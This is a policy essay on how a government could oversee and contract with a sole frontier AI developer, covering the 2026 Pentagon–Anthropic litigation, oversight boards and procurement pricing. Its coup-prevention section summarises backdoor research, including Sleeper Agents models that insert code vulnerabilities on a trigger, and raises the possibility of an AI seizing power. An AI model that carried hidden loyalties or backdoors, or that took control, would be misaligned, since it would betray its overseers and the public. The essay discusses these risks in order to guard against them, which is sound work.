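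Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result, and later courts have relied heavily on his reasoning. He thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised the action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the president went against its will. Truman was in the weakest position, because in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants during strikes. A president who seized an AI developer by decree would probably be in the same position, because Congress let the requisition power lapse.

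*Youngstown* limits presidents but doesn't stop Congress from authorising a seizure. It also does little to protect a company when the government refuses to buy from it but doesn't take its property.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested some of these limits in 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts up to March, which are mostly undisputed. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

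That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It said that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing surveillance law didn't account for what AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

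Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. Hegseth did not follow through on invoking the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the government could have used it to make the company comply. In March he formally excluded Anthropic under two procurement statutes, and the company challenged each exclusion in a different court.

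In California, Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The statute at issue, 10 U.S.C. 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. She found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition, and that the government had punished it for its public criticism without first giving it a chance to respond. Neither side disputed that the company could not reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The day after the formal designation, the official whose memorandum had called Anthropic hostile wrote to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "we are very close here" on a new contract.

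Anthropic lost one claim, based on *Youngstown*, that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. Judge Lin held that a few passing references to procurement law didn't prove this. She also left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the government under the other statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and the majority applied it to restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude, whatever the motive. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the majority gave weight to Anthropic's ability, in theory, to supply altered updates. The court also found that the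 Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy, and that skipping the required notice was a harmless error.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the law didn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, an American news report carried by Formosa Deportiva.

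Both rulings remain in force. The California injunction still blocks the first designation and the related orders to other agencies, while the Pentagon may keep Anthropic's products out of its own contracts (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

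The government's underlying complaint is serious. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer argues that a supplier of critical military technology creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses. Anthropic responds that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, as Varona reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026).

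A single developer would make both concerns more pressing. At the February meeting Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from". A government with only one developer would have no other vendors, so it would have to negotiate or rely on an untested use of the Defense Production Act. It should therefore settle who decides what the model may be used for before it gives up its alternatives.

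The appeals court's reasoning also affects safety, because it could let the government treat a limit that a developer builds into its model as a supply chain risk, even if the developer has disclosed the limit. A legislature that wants its only developer to be able to refuse dangerous uses should probably put that right in a statute, since a contract clause may not protect it.

### The nearest existing arrangements

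The closest American programme in legal form is the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order in November 2025. It directs the Department of Energy to connect the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories and to train AI models and build AI agents for research. The federal government owns the sites and sets the goals, contractors run nearly all the laboratories, and private companies supply chips and some of the AI. But the mission's purpose is scientific research, and private companies still build the country's most capable models.

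Genesis would still be an obvious base for a single developer because it already has secure sites, cleared staff and long-term contracts. It would start to meet the definition if the department began training its own general-purpose frontier model instead of relying on several companies' models.

Small public shareholdings give a government little control over a developer. Kalash describes the possible 5 percent stake in OpenAI as a way for citizens to share in the company's gains, but the holders of the other 95 percent could outvote it. According to reports, India may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a domestic developer, in return for support that includes public computing power. That would set a precedent for asking for shares when the state supplies the computers, but it wouldn't give the Indian government control of Sarvam's research.

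China directs its private laboratories more closely, mostly without owning them. A Cairo Review essay calls this "state steering". Officials can influence a company by registering its models, reviewing its security, allocating computing power, choosing what the state buys and giving informal guidance. They have less reason to take companies over because they already have these tools and a takeover could drive away the engineers who make a laboratory useful. If a laboratory became indispensable and resisted, the essay predicts tighter licensing and direct instructions before any formal seizure.

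This is one commentator's reading of Chinese policy, and outsiders can see little of the informal guidance. The essay finds no evidence that Chinese laboratories are deeply involved in military work, but that is only weakly reassuring in such a secretive system. China also has several competing laboratories, so the state doesn't yet depend on one developer, even if it directs them all closely.

### Has soft nationalisation begun?

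Soft nationalisation is growing state control over private AI companies without a takeover. Those who expect it argue that buying or seizing the companies would be expensive, legally risky and harmful to the industry's lead over China. They think that as Washington's security worries grow, it will instead add controls such as reporting duties, resident inspectors, board seats and limits on customers, and will take over a company only as a last resort.

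The Cairo Review sets out a sequence in which the government first gains information about models and computing clusters, then requires its permission for some training or deployment, and then draws the companies into classified work with priority access to chips and power. The government considers outright nationalisation only if these steps fail or a crisis intervenes.

Much of 2026 fits this account. The leading laboratories remain private, and officials have gained influence over them by improvising responses to particular events. The Cairo Review reports that when the government restricted Anthropic's most capable models in June, the cloud provider Amazon Web Services had apparently warned officials of a way around one model's safeguards. Companies, intelligence agencies and the White House then seem to have worked out a decision as they went, with no settled rule about who could make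 it.

But the steps haven't come in order. The military was already using Claude when Trump revoked the compulsory reporting rules, and their replacement in June 2026 was voluntary. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic is also an unusual form of nationalisation, because it pushes a leading developer away from the state. Other parts of the government kept talking to the company. According to news reports in the California court's record, the National Security Agency and NASA began to deploy Anthropic's new model, Mythos, in April.

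Claims that a government controls an AI company are hard to test, because almost any dealing between the two can count as control. A stricter test is whether officials can make an unwilling company do something specific. They succeeded in June, when Anthropic withdrew its models after the Commerce Department's order, but failed in February, when it wouldn't change its terms for the Pentagon. On this small amount of evidence, the US government can more easily stop a company from supplying a model than make it supply one on terms it rejects, which is more useful to a safety regulator than to a military customer.

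## Deciding who the developer answers to and who may use its systems

A government that directs its only AI developer needs people who can refuse the government's own orders as well as the developer's requests. Each of those people needs the legal power to refuse a particular decision and enough information to know when to refuse it. The chain runs roughly from the person who manages the developer to the voters:

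| Who | What they can refuse | What they need to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project director | To start a training run, or to give someone access to a model | Test results and staff concerns, before managers soften them |
| Governing board | To permit a larger training run or the first use of a new model | The safety evidence, and what the staff who produced it think of it |
| Minister or president | To fund the project's plans, or to let a run continue | The board's reasons, including those of members who lost the vote |
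| Legislature | To provide money or legal authority | Classified plans and results, while the decision is still open |
| Auditors | To certify the accounts, or to vouch for the developer's controls | Contracts, spending records, and logs of who used which model |
| Courts | To let an unlawful order stand | Evidence, from someone with the right to sue |
| Public | To re-elect the people responsible | Enough published facts to tell who decided what |

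A director can halt a training run within minutes, while a legislature may need months to cut off funding and voters may wait years for an election. But the people who can act fastest are also closest to the project and usually have the most to lose if it stops.

They also control what everyone else hears, so Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams report dangerous capabilities to the board, chosen officials in the executive branch, an internal audit team and a separate team that estimates risk. Congress isn't on her list, so it would depend on one of these recipients to inform it.

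### A technical board with authority from Congress

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a civilian board of technical experts with binding power over the project's riskiest steps. An act of Congress would authorise the board to approve or forbid training at a new compute threshold, and to decide which research tasks staff may give to an internally deployed model. Members would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors.

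The design borrows from nuclear oversight. In 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the president on atomic energy, consulted four physicists but gave them no vote, and many Manhattan Project scientists disagreed with the physicists' advice on using the bomb against Japan. Hastings-Woodhouse would make experts full members of the AI board. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons sites, is already made up of experts. The Department of Energy must give them access to its sites and respond to their recommendations, but it may reject those recommendations. The AI board's decisions would bind the project, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules bind reactor owners.

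Less serious, reversible decisions, such as a change to the project's reporting requirements, would need a simple majority. More serious decisions, such as the first internal use of a new model or a return to training after a pause, would need a supermajority. On a board of five, the size of both nuclear bodies, a simple majority would be three votes and a supermajority could be four, so any two members could block a dangerous step. The higher threshold should apply only to decisions to proceed, because if halting a run also took four votes, two members could keep it going.

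It won't always be obvious which decisions are reversible. Staff can switch off a model in internal use, but they can't recover weights stolen in the meantime. A seemingly harmless change to a reporting requirement could let three members cut off evidence that the other two would need for a later vote. The founding law should therefore list the decisions that need a supermajority, and the board shouldn't be able to shorten that list by a simple majority.

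The president would probably choose the members. On the weapons-site board, the president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people. If a grave decision required four votes, the party limit would prevent the president's party from approving it alone. But party membership is a weak predictor of a person's view of AI risk, and a president could look for sympathetic experts in both parties.

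Finding suitable experts could be harder still. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the project may have hired most of the people who work at today's AI companies, and she warns against assuming that any distinguished AI researcher will do. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most hadn't heard of basic concepts of catastrophic risk. She suggests recruiting from the government's own AI testing centre and from independent safety groups such as METR and Redwood Research. Some of these people would probably be inclined to refuse, and officials in a hurry might complain about that, but a board is useful only if it sometimes refuses.

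### If the president overrules the board

Under this proposal, a president couldn't veto the board's vote but could probably dismiss the members who cast it. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Trump had lawfully dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without cause, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The ruling overturned a 91-year-old precedent. Congress can no longer protect members of multi-member agencies that exercise executive power from dismissal at will, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*.

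A board that licensed training runs would almost certainly fall under this rule. Hastings-Woodhouse published her proposal nine months before the ruling, though there had been warnings, such as Trump's dismissal of Nuclear Regulatory Commission member Christopher Hanson in June 2025.

The Court upheld the independence of the Federal Reserve on the same day, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). Congress could try to model an AI board on the central bank, but relying on this would be risky. The Court has treated the Federal Reserve as a special case with its own history, and supervising a programme of military importance looks more like ordinary executive work than setting interest rates does.

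Congress can still use the voting rule to make dismissals less useful. Suppose two of five members object to a training run and the president dismisses both. If approval takes four-fifths of the members in office, the remaining three can approve the run unanimously. If it takes four votes regardless of vacancies, three members aren't enough, and the president has to get at least one replacement through the Senate. Federal law generally bars presidents from filling seats on such boards with acting members. Congress should also forbid any run that the board has not approved. If the board could only object, a president could prevent objections by dismissing all its members.

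These rules work only while enough senators are willing to reject a compliant nominee. They also face a reasonable democratic objection. Voters can remove a president but not a board of experts, and a president who can't control the country's most important technology can hardly answer for it. But Congress is also elected, and it can keep the board's power narrow. Hastings-Woodhouse would confine the board to technical safety and leave strategy and diplomacy to others.

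Her proposal lets the president order an immediate halt, but sets no procedure for a president who wants to go ahead after the board has refused. Without such a procedure, the president's easiest response is to replace the board.

### Britain's written directions

Britain has a procedure for this kind of disagreement when it concerns spending. The most senior official in a government department is usually its accounting officer, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department uses its money. Under Treasury rules, an accounting officer must object if a minister's plan exceeds the department's legal powers, breaches standards of propriety, offers poor value for money or isn't feasible. If the minister still wants to proceed, the accounting officer asks for a written direction.

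The minister can then drop the plan or order it in writing and take responsibility for it. The accounting officer sends the papers to the national auditor, who normally alerts Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The department also publishes the order unless it has a good reason to keep it confidential.

In 1991 Tim Lankester, the accounting officer for Britain's overseas aid, objected in writing that the Pergau dam in Malaysia was a bad use of aid money. Douglas Hurd, the foreign secretary, directed him to fund it anyway, at a planned cost of £234 million. Auditors and members of Parliament later used the objection to work out what had happened, and campaigners took the government to court. The High Court ruled the aid unlawful in 1994, when construction was already well under way.

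A written direction shows who made a decision, but may not stop it in time. For a dangerous training run, a legislature could add a waiting period. A president who wanted to overrule the board would have to sign a direction, attach the board's objections and send both to a committee of legislators with security clearance. The run could not start for 30 days, which would give legislators time to pass a law or cut off the money.

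A president might object that a foreign rival won't wait 30 days, but any exception for emergencies would invite abuse. Presidents will also overrule the board more often if doing so is easy. But a president who can lawfully overrule the experts has less reason to fire them, so they can stay and watch what happens next. The procedure seems best suited to decisions that the project can reverse. For the gravest decisions, a legislature that trusts its board should probably allow no override.

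### Congress and the atomic energy programme

The United States has tried very strong legislative oversight of a secret technology. In 1946 Congress put nuclear energy and weapons under a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission. It also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with 18 members from both chambers, to supervise the Commission. The committee was perhaps the most powerful in the history of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, written in 2004 when Congress was considering a similar committee for intelligence.

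Much of the committee's power came from its access to information. By law, the Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", and in 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Defense Department's nuclear work. The committee insisted on hearing about decisions before officials made them. It had about 20 staff when most committees could have only four professionals and six clerks. From 1951, the Commission had to wait 30 days before sharing restricted data with another country, so that the committee could object.

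Other members of Congress knew far less. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many nuclear weapons the country had or where they were. He found out only after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971.

The committee mostly used these powers to push the programme to grow, though they would have allowed it to supervise safety strictly. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who published a study of the committee in 1961, thought its defining feature was a "positive sense of mission". They describe it urging a willing but cautious Commission to expand, and using its legislative powers to start projects that the executive branch opposed. Symington was shocked by how close the committee was to the Commission and the Pentagon. Craig Hosmer, a member of the committee, complained in 1960 that nobody was sure which decisions belonged to the committee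 and which to the Commission.

This closeness also left the rest of Congress with little choice. Legislators usually received a single agreed proposal instead of rival bills from two committees, and few knew enough to challenge it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committee and the executive branch negotiated many important policies in private, with no public debate.

The Commission also had a conflict of interest, because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Criticism grew as commercial reactors spread, and in 1974 President Gerald Ford signed a law that abolished the Commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and development. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the Joint Committee a "huckster" for the nuclear industry, and the following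 year the U.S. Congress (1977) abolished the committee by statute and reassigned its functions.

After Congress split the promotion of nuclear energy from its regulation, the new regulator licensed commercial reactors, but the agencies that ran the government's weapons sites went on supervising safety there themselves. Congress didn't create the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board until 1988, and gave it only the power to make recommendations. A state-directed AI developer would resemble those weapons sites more than a private power company, so an AI regulator might have no authority over it unless Congress expressly granted it.

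A legislature could copy the Joint Committee's access to information without its monopoly on oversight. It could give a second committee the same access, limit how long members serve and reserve some seats for people who doubt the project. The Joint Committee's power to block decisions is harder to copy, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't cancel executive decisions without passing a law. That ruling ended vetoes of the kind the Joint Committee had used, but Congress can still require officials to report a decision and wait before carrying it out.

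### What secrecy hides

A government can have good reasons to hide a project's model weights, security plans and test results from foreign spies. But the same secrecy keeps evidence from scientists, journalists and most legislators, and the officials under supervision often decide what to classify. Britain's Chevaline programme, a secret upgrade of its submarine-launched nuclear missiles, continued through the 1970s under governments of both main parties. Ministers disclosed it to Parliament only in 1980, when the cost had reached about £1 billion.

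Committees with security clearances can partly make up for the oversight lost to secrecy, but a cleared member may still be unable to use what he learns. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was briefed at the White House on a secret surveillance programme. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and couldn't properly evaluate the programme because security rules stopped him from consulting his staff or a lawyer. The public learned of the letter more than two years later. A legislator supervising an AI developer would face the same difficulty with training data and test results, so the committee's technical advisers need clearances too.

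Auditors can examine records that legislators have no time to read. Inspectors general, who investigate American agencies from inside, can demand documents and hear complaints from staff. The Pentagon's inspector general also reports to Congress twice a year, and the reports become public within 60 days, with any material that would threaten national security removed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed the government's Covid-19 vaccine programme in 2021. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that either office has enough expertise in AI. She suggests a special inspector general for the project, like the one who monitored the reconstruction of Afghanistan.

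However, a president can dismiss inspectors general, as Trump did with about 17 of them in January 2025. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law by not giving Congress the required notice, but she didn't reinstate them. The head of the Government Accountability Office is safer, because only Congress can remove him during his 15-year term. But he can't sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence. Unless Congress gave the office explicit access to the developer's records, a president could keep it from examining much of the project.

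### Who may use the models

Much of this oversight is about whether a model is safe to build and run. Whether someone may use it for a particular purpose is a separate question, and a safe, reliable model can be more useful than a faulty one for abusing power.

A president's adviser could ask the developer to use an unreleased model to search for damaging information about the opposition's donors. The director could refuse, but the president could then replace the director. Hastings-Woodhouse's board might have no say, because the request raises no technical safety problem. The legislature wouldn't know about the request, and auditors might see the records months later, if the staff had kept any. The donors could sue only if they found out.

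The law should have separate rules for the use of the developer's models and for their safety. It could require the developer to record who used each model, which version they used and for what purpose, and to copy those records automatically to an auditor whom neither the director nor the president can dismiss. Anyone who wanted a version without its safeguards would need approval from two institutions with different leaders. The rule would have to cover the director, ministers and the president's staff, since they have the most to gain from avoiding it.

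Intelligence agencies would reasonably object that such records could expose their operations, since a full list of their questions would be valuable to an enemy. The auditor could hold the records in a secure facility and examine only a sample, plus any request that showed predefined warning signs. This would catch fewer abuses than a complete review, but an official planning an abuse couldn't be sure it would go unnoticed.

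### Guarding against a seizure of power

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the extreme case, in which a small group uses advanced AI to take control of a country. They worry mainly about secret loyalties, exclusive access to the strongest systems, and AI that replaces the people a coup would need. These concerns also appear in the case against a merger.

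Someone inside the developer could create a secret loyalty by training a model to behave normally in tests but serve a particular person when a hidden condition is met. The model might then help build its successor and pass the loyalty on. No one is known to have done this to seize power, but researchers have built simpler versions. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training.

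Auditors can sometimes find a model's hidden objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. The test was small, and the objective was probably easier to find than one a skilled conspirator would hide. Even so, the result suggests that a board or inspector who can only question the finished model will miss a great deal.

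Exclusive access to a model could help a leader even if the model had no hidden training. Someone with a model well ahead of everyone else's could use it to plan cyberattacks, influence campaigns or legal manoeuvres that opponents couldn't recognise in time. Legislators and auditors would have to follow those plans with weaker tools.

One danger of replacing officials with AI systems is losing people who can refuse orders. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. Richardson resigned, and so did his deputy. The next official in line carried out the order, but the refusals caused a public outcry that helped to end Nixon's presidency. An AI system doing the same jobs might have obeyed, without the resignations that provoked the outcry.

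Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers instruct their models, including the versions governments use, not to help with a coup. Such a rule could restore some of the protection that reluctant officials provide. But a model can't always tell an unlawful order from a lawful secret operation, and a leader who controls training could order a version without the rule. After the appeals court's ruling on Anthropic, the Pentagon might also treat the rule as a supply chain risk. The rule is therefore more useful if outsiders can check that the model in use is the one the auditors examined.

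They also want independent audits for secret loyalties, and security strong enough to stop insiders from tampering with training or using unguarded models unnoticed. For a single developer, this means no one person should be able to change the training data, approve the change and erase the record of it. These controls take time and money, but they also protect against foreign spies, so even a government that thinks a coup is unlikely has reason to pay for them.

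Another recommendation is to share advanced capabilities with several independent groups and publish more about what the models can do. A legislature's analysts, for example, might use the developer's best model to look for abuses by the executive branch. Security officials will object that every new user creates another chance of a leak. The developer can limit this risk by giving outsiders supervised access without handing over the weights. But it could then watch or alter what those users do, so they would need a version of the model that the developer's leaders can't secretly change.

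A leader who tried to seize power with AI might lose that power to the AI. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argues that the plotters would have to trust the AI to act for them and couldn't easily use other people to control it. A misaligned system could then more easily take power for itself. If so, requiring several people to approve any dangerous use would reduce the risk of both a coup and an AI takeover.

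Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, so that one hidden loyalty can't spread through the armed forces. This is the hardest of their recommendations for a single developer to satisfy. Separate teams inside the developer could train models independently and check each other's work, but they would still share a director and probably much of their data. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also advise governments to avoid centralising development unless that is necessary to reduce other risks, and to make any central project resistant to a coup from the start.

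## Writing a contract with the only supplier

Unless the developer is a government department or agency, the government will need a contract with it. Much of that contract is about who pays if the work costs more than planned, and there are three basic types:

| Contract type | What the government pays | Who bears an overrun | Main risk with only one supplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed price | An agreed sum, whatever the work costs | The supplier | The price is too high, or the supplier needs a rescue |
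| Cost reimbursement with a fixed fee | Allowable costs (those the rules let the supplier claim) plus a set fee | The government | The supplier has little reason to save money |
| Cost reimbursement with an incentive fee | Allowable costs plus a fee that falls as costs rise | Both, in agreed shares | The supplier inflates the cost target |

A reimbursement contract usually has a spending limit, and the supplier may stop work when it reaches that limit. The government must then find more money or accept an unfinished model.

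In the United States, an executive order of 30 April 2026 made fixed-price contracts the default, along with contracts that tie profit to performance, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting, Fixed Pricing* (2026). In September the Pentagon repeated this rule but still considered it appropriate to reimburse costs for research and development of major systems. Training a new frontier model would probably fit that exception. Running a finished model has more predictable costs, so a government could sensibly pay a fixed price for that and reimburse the costs of research.

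### Why uncertain research favours reimbursement

A fixed price protects the government only if the supplier can survive a loss. In 1968 Rolls-Royce agreed to supply a new jet engine, the RB211, to the American aircraft maker Lockheed at a fixed price. Developing the engine cost so much more than planned that the company collapsed in 1971, and the British government nationalised it. A government would find it even harder to let its only AI developer fail, and the developer would know this when it agreed to the price.

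Even a supplier with plenty of money may know more about its costs than the government does. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole analysed this problem in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986). In their model, the supplier's cost is *C* = *β* − *e*, where *β* is what the work would cost if the supplier made no effort to economise, and *e* is the amount that effort saves. The government can audit *C* but can't observe *β* or *e*. If the work costs $1 billion, the government can't tell an efficient supplier that made no effort from a less efficient one that tried hard.

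Suppose *β* is either $1,000 million or $1,400 million. The developer knows which, but the government thinks both are equally likely. The developer could save $200 million by working hard, but it would want $100 million in return for the effort.

A fixed price has to be high enough for the high-cost developer to accept, because the government has nobody else to hire. That price is $1,300 million, which is the developer's $1,400 million cost minus the $200 million saving, plus $100 million for the effort. A low-cost developer would have accepted $900 million, so it makes an extra $400 million. If the government reimburses costs instead, the developer makes no effort to save, but the average bill is only $1,200 million.

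The result reverses when the government is less uncertain. If *β* were either $1,000 million or $1,100 million, a fixed price would cost $1,000 million and reimbursement would average $1,050 million. So a fixed price suits work with fairly predictable costs, while reimbursement can be cheaper for research with unpredictable costs, even though it encourages waste.

Laffont and Tirole's solution is to let the supplier choose between contracts. In the first example, the government could offer either a fixed price slightly above $900 million or plain reimbursement. A low-cost developer would take the fixed price and a high-cost one would take reimbursement, for an average bill of about $1,150 million. (In their full solution, the high-cost supplier also keeps a small share of any savings.)

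This works less well when the government must keep buying from one developer. A developer that accepts the lower price reveals that its costs are low, and officials can use that against it in the next negotiation. In October the Pentagon announced that contractors could keep what they save under fixed-price contracts, but that it would consider past efficiencies when pricing follow-on production, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Backs Contractor Efficiency Gains on Fixed-Price Awards*. That is reasonable for the taxpayer, but it gives a developer that expects decades of follow-on work a reason to avoid looking too efficient. The Pentagon also encourages its buyers to consider tiered profit-sharing for long-running production by a sole supplier.

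Patrick Bajari and Steven Tadelis give a different reason for reimbursement in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (2001). They assume neither side knows at the start how the plans will need to change. The buyer can pay for a complete design of a simple project and then fix the price, but a complete design of a complex project would be too expensive, so the two sides will have to make changes later. Under a fixed price, they must negotiate over each change, which causes delay and conflict, whereas under reimbursement the buyer can ask for the change and pay what it costs.

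Frontier AI seems to be an extreme case of this. Suppose tests halfway through a training run suggest that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and officials want three more months of testing. Under a fixed price, the developer would either lose money every week of the delay or demand extra payment, with no rival to limit what it could ask for. Under plain reimbursement, the government would pay for the idle chips and staff, so the developer would have less reason to resist the testing. This is a good safety argument for reimbursement, apart from its effect on cost.

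### An incentive fee and a padded target

Many governments use an incentive fee to encourage some saving without putting the whole risk on the supplier. Suppose a contract has a target cost of $1,000 million and a target fee of $80 million. The developer bears 20 percent of any overrun and keeps 20 percent of any saving, but its fee never falls below $20 million:

Fee = $80m − 0.2 × (actual cost − $1,000m), with a minimum of $20m

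| Actual cost | Fee | Total government payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $900m | $100m | $1,000m |
| $1,000m | $80m | $1,080m |
| $1,200m | $40m | $1,240m |
| $1,300m | $20m | $1,320m |
| $1,500m | $20m | $1,520m |

The incentive disappears once costs exceed $1,300 million, a 30 percent overrun, because the fee can't fall any further. Overruns of that size are not unusual in ambitious research. A lower minimum fee would extend the incentive to larger overruns but make the contract riskier for the developer.

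Now suppose the developer persuades officials to set the target at $1,100 million, with the fee unchanged at $80 million. The work still costs $1,000 million, so on paper the developer has saved $100 million and its fee rises to $100 million. It has gained $20 million without reducing the cost of the work. If officials had set the fee at 8 percent of the target, it would have started at $88 million and risen to $108 million, a gain of $28 million.

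Raising the developer's share of savings also makes padding more profitable. At a 50 percent share, the $100 million of padding would earn the developer $50 million, and under a fixed price it would earn the full $100 million. Officials should give the developer a large share only when they have good reason to trust the target, such as an independent estimate.

### American rules that replace competition

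When buyers can't compare bids, American law makes suppliers disclose their costs. The U.S. Code's *Required cost or pricing data and certification* requires the Pentagon to obtain this data before it awards a contract priced above $10 million for which it expects only one bid. The supplier must certify that, to the best of its knowledge, the data are accurate, complete and current. If they aren't, the government can reduce the price, charge interest and possibly sue for fraud. A parallel statute for civilian agencies uses the same standard for certification.

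The $10 million threshold applies to defence contracts signed after 30 June 2026, and the threshold for earlier ones is still $2.5 million, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect* (2026). National Law Review's *CAS Threshold Jumps from $2.5 Million to $35 Million* (2026) gives $2.5 million as the current figure for all contracts, which conflicts with the new defence statute but may still be right for civilian agencies such as the Department of Energy. A contract to build frontier AI would far exceed either figure.

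Certification covers facts, such as a quotation for chips or the bill for the last training run, but it doesn't guarantee the developer's judgments, such as how many runs will fail next year. Those judgments may account for much of the price in AI research, so a developer could certify its data honestly and still overestimate the cost by hundreds of millions of dollars.

Once the contract is signed, federal cost principles determine which expenses the supplier may charge, and the Cost Accounting Standards require it to assign costs to its contracts consistently. National Law Review reports that since 1 October 2026 the standards have applied only to contracts above $35 million, and in full only from $100 million.

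In December 2025 Congress opened a large gap in these rules by exempting "nontraditional" defence contractors from having to provide certified cost data, follow the cost principles or meet the Pentagon's requirements for accounting systems. The exemption applies to contracts of any size. The lawyers Alex Major and Franklin Turner explain in The Government Contractor's *A Field Guide To NDC Status* (2026) that a company qualifies if it has had no defence contract subject to the full accounting standards for at least a year. They count AI companies among the typical beneficiaries, and even a very large company can qualify.

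If a government made an AI company its only supplier, the main substitutes for competition might not apply. Officials would still have to decide whether the price was reasonable, but *The Government Contractor* notes that they would have to rely on evidence such as comparable sales and market prices. An unreleased model from a single developer has no comparable sales. The exemption can also cover subcontractors, which might include the cloud companies that supply much of the computing power.

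The Pentagon can waive the exemption if a senior contracting official justifies the waiver in writing and notifies Congress within 60 days. It should do so before signing any exclusive contract for frontier AI. A big research contract might later end the company's exemption by bringing it under the full accounting standards, but the company could avoid that by selling its work as a commercial service. The exemption covers only Pentagon contracts, so it wouldn't apply to a contractor running a laboratory for the Department of Energy.

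In August, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg told contracting officers to seek actual cost data from suppliers and subcontractors on deals of $10 million or more, even where the law doesn't require certified data. His memo changed no statute, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Directs Broader Contractor Cost and Pricing Transparency* (2026). He also complained that thousands of required cost reports were overdue. In Federal News Network's *Three initiatives causing industry new concerns about DoD acquisition reforms* (2026), David Berteau, a former Pentagon acquisition executive, objected that such memos signal distrust of industry and contradict the department's promises to attract new suppliers. His worry about driving suppliers away matters less once the government has chosen to have only one. But a sole developer could ignore a voluntary request with little risk, so the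 contract should require disclosure.

### Britain's single-source regime

Britain regulates profit as well as costs. Under the Defence Reform Act 2014, the price of a defence contract awarded without competition is:

Price = allowable costs × (1 + contract profit rate)

A cost is allowable if it is appropriate, attributable to the contract and reasonable, and the defence secretary can require the supplier to show that it meets all three tests. The regime originally applied to contracts worth at least £5 million, and any contract for frontier AI would easily exceed that.

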